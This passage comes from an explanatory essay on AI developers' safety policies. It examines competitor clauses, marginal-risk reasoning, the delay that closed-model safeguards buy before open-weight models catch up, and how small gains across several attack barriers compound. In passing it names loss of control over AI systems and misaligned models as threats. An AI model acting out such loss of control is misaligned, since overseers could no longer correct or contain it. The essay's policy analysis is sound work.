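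The argument is much weaker for accidents. A person who receives dangerous medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for it, so each company that relaxes its safeguards puts its own users at risk. Loss of control over AI systems is similar. Williams and colleagues note that if one poorly protected model has a 1 per cent chance of causing it, a second could double that chance. Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this distinction. It lists competitors' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misuse, but not in the corresponding list for automated AI research and misaligned models.

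Even where substitution is complete, a company has to judge its competitor's safeguards correctly. It can see only some of them and has an incentive to underrate them. Suppose two developers each stop 90 per cent of misuse, and each underestimates the other's figure by 10 points. The first thinks the second stops 80 per cent and relaxes to 81, believing it is still the more careful one. The second then thinks the first stops 71 per cent and relaxes to 72, after which the first relaxes to 63. OpenAI's requirement to share information could stop this decline, but only if the competitor corrects the estimate in time.

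The objection that marginal risk excuses a collective failure applies even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. With any one developer removed, it would be 76 per cent, so each can say that it adds only 7 percentage points. The five contributions add up to 36 points, and nobody seems to be responsible for the other 47. If all five shared a single flaw and could only fail together, the total risk would be 30 per cent and each developer's marginal contribution would be zero.

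Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation uses a relative standard, but requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This tends to raise the standard over time, whereas using the least careful competitor as the baseline tends to lower it.

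Clauses about competitors can also weaken coordination. A developer that expects others to relax their safeguards as soon as one does has less reason to keep its own, and the first to relax could lead the rest to follow. In theory, the threat of matching a competitor's weaker safeguards might deter it from weakening them, but only if it would lose something when others followed. Anthropic's promise to match strong safeguards gives competitors a better reason to adopt them. Critics argue that developers should negotiate a limit on total risk, and that treating marginal risk as normal makes such an agreement seem unnecessary.

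### How long a safeguard on a closed model matters

Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its protections. Someone refused by a closed model can therefore wait for an open one to catch up. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. The gap can differ between dangers, partly because a developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for cyberattacks.

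A delay of a few months may seem hardly worth the trouble, but it applies to each new generation of closed models. Suppose the risk from unprotected models doubles every year as they improve. If attackers can use only models that are L months behind, the risk at any moment is lower by:

reduction = 1 − 2^(−L/12)

The figure is 16 per cent for a three-month lag and 31 per cent for a lag of six and a half months. The doubling rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that safeguards on closed models always work and that open models have none.

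The delay also depends on every leading closed developer keeping its safeguards. If one drops them, attackers who can switch to its model no longer have to wait. The first company to relax its safeguards causes most of the harm, and the others can say, more or less correctly, that relaxing theirs too would add little. A clause about competitors excuses only the companies that follow, but each one that follows makes the delay harder to restore.

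The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. With six months' warning, software makers can use a closed model to find weaknesses. Even a company that takes 30 days to install a fix may then be protected before attackers have an equally capable model. Six months is much less useful against a new virus if vaccines and new laws take longer. Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction in its security rules, noting that defence against cyberattacks could potentially be automated, while defences against some biological and other weapons are difficult to build.

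### One technology, several barriers

A general-purpose model can lower many barriers at once. The same improvement in reasoning may help an attacker plan an experiment, write software and manage suppliers. Google DeepMind calls such abilities "cross-cutting" and includes scientific understanding and tool use among them.

Testing one barrier at a time can miss the combined effect of small changes to several. In the earlier example, four independent barriers each let through 10 per cent of attempts. If every release raises each pass rate by about 1.2 per cent of its current value, the total risk rises by 5 per cent a release. After 20 releases, each pass rate has grown only from 10 to 12.8 per cent, but the risk is 2.65 times what it was. A trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change in a single barrier, whereas the novice laboratory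 trial had 153 people altogether.

A series of results showing no effect can also mislead, as with the criminal group whose extra skill was useless until it found more materials. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one would attribute the whole increase in risk to the last release, or miss it if the final change came from outside AI.

AI that speeds up AI research could affect every barrier. Anthropic warns that such AI alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The 20 releases in the example might then arrive in months instead of years, leaving less time to notice the accumulation or respond to it.

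Tests of a whole attack avoid some of these problems because they measure the combined effect directly. The UK AI Security Institute runs such tests for hacking on simulated networks. In biology, researchers can safely test only parts of an attack, using harmless substitutes, and have to estimate how the parts combine.
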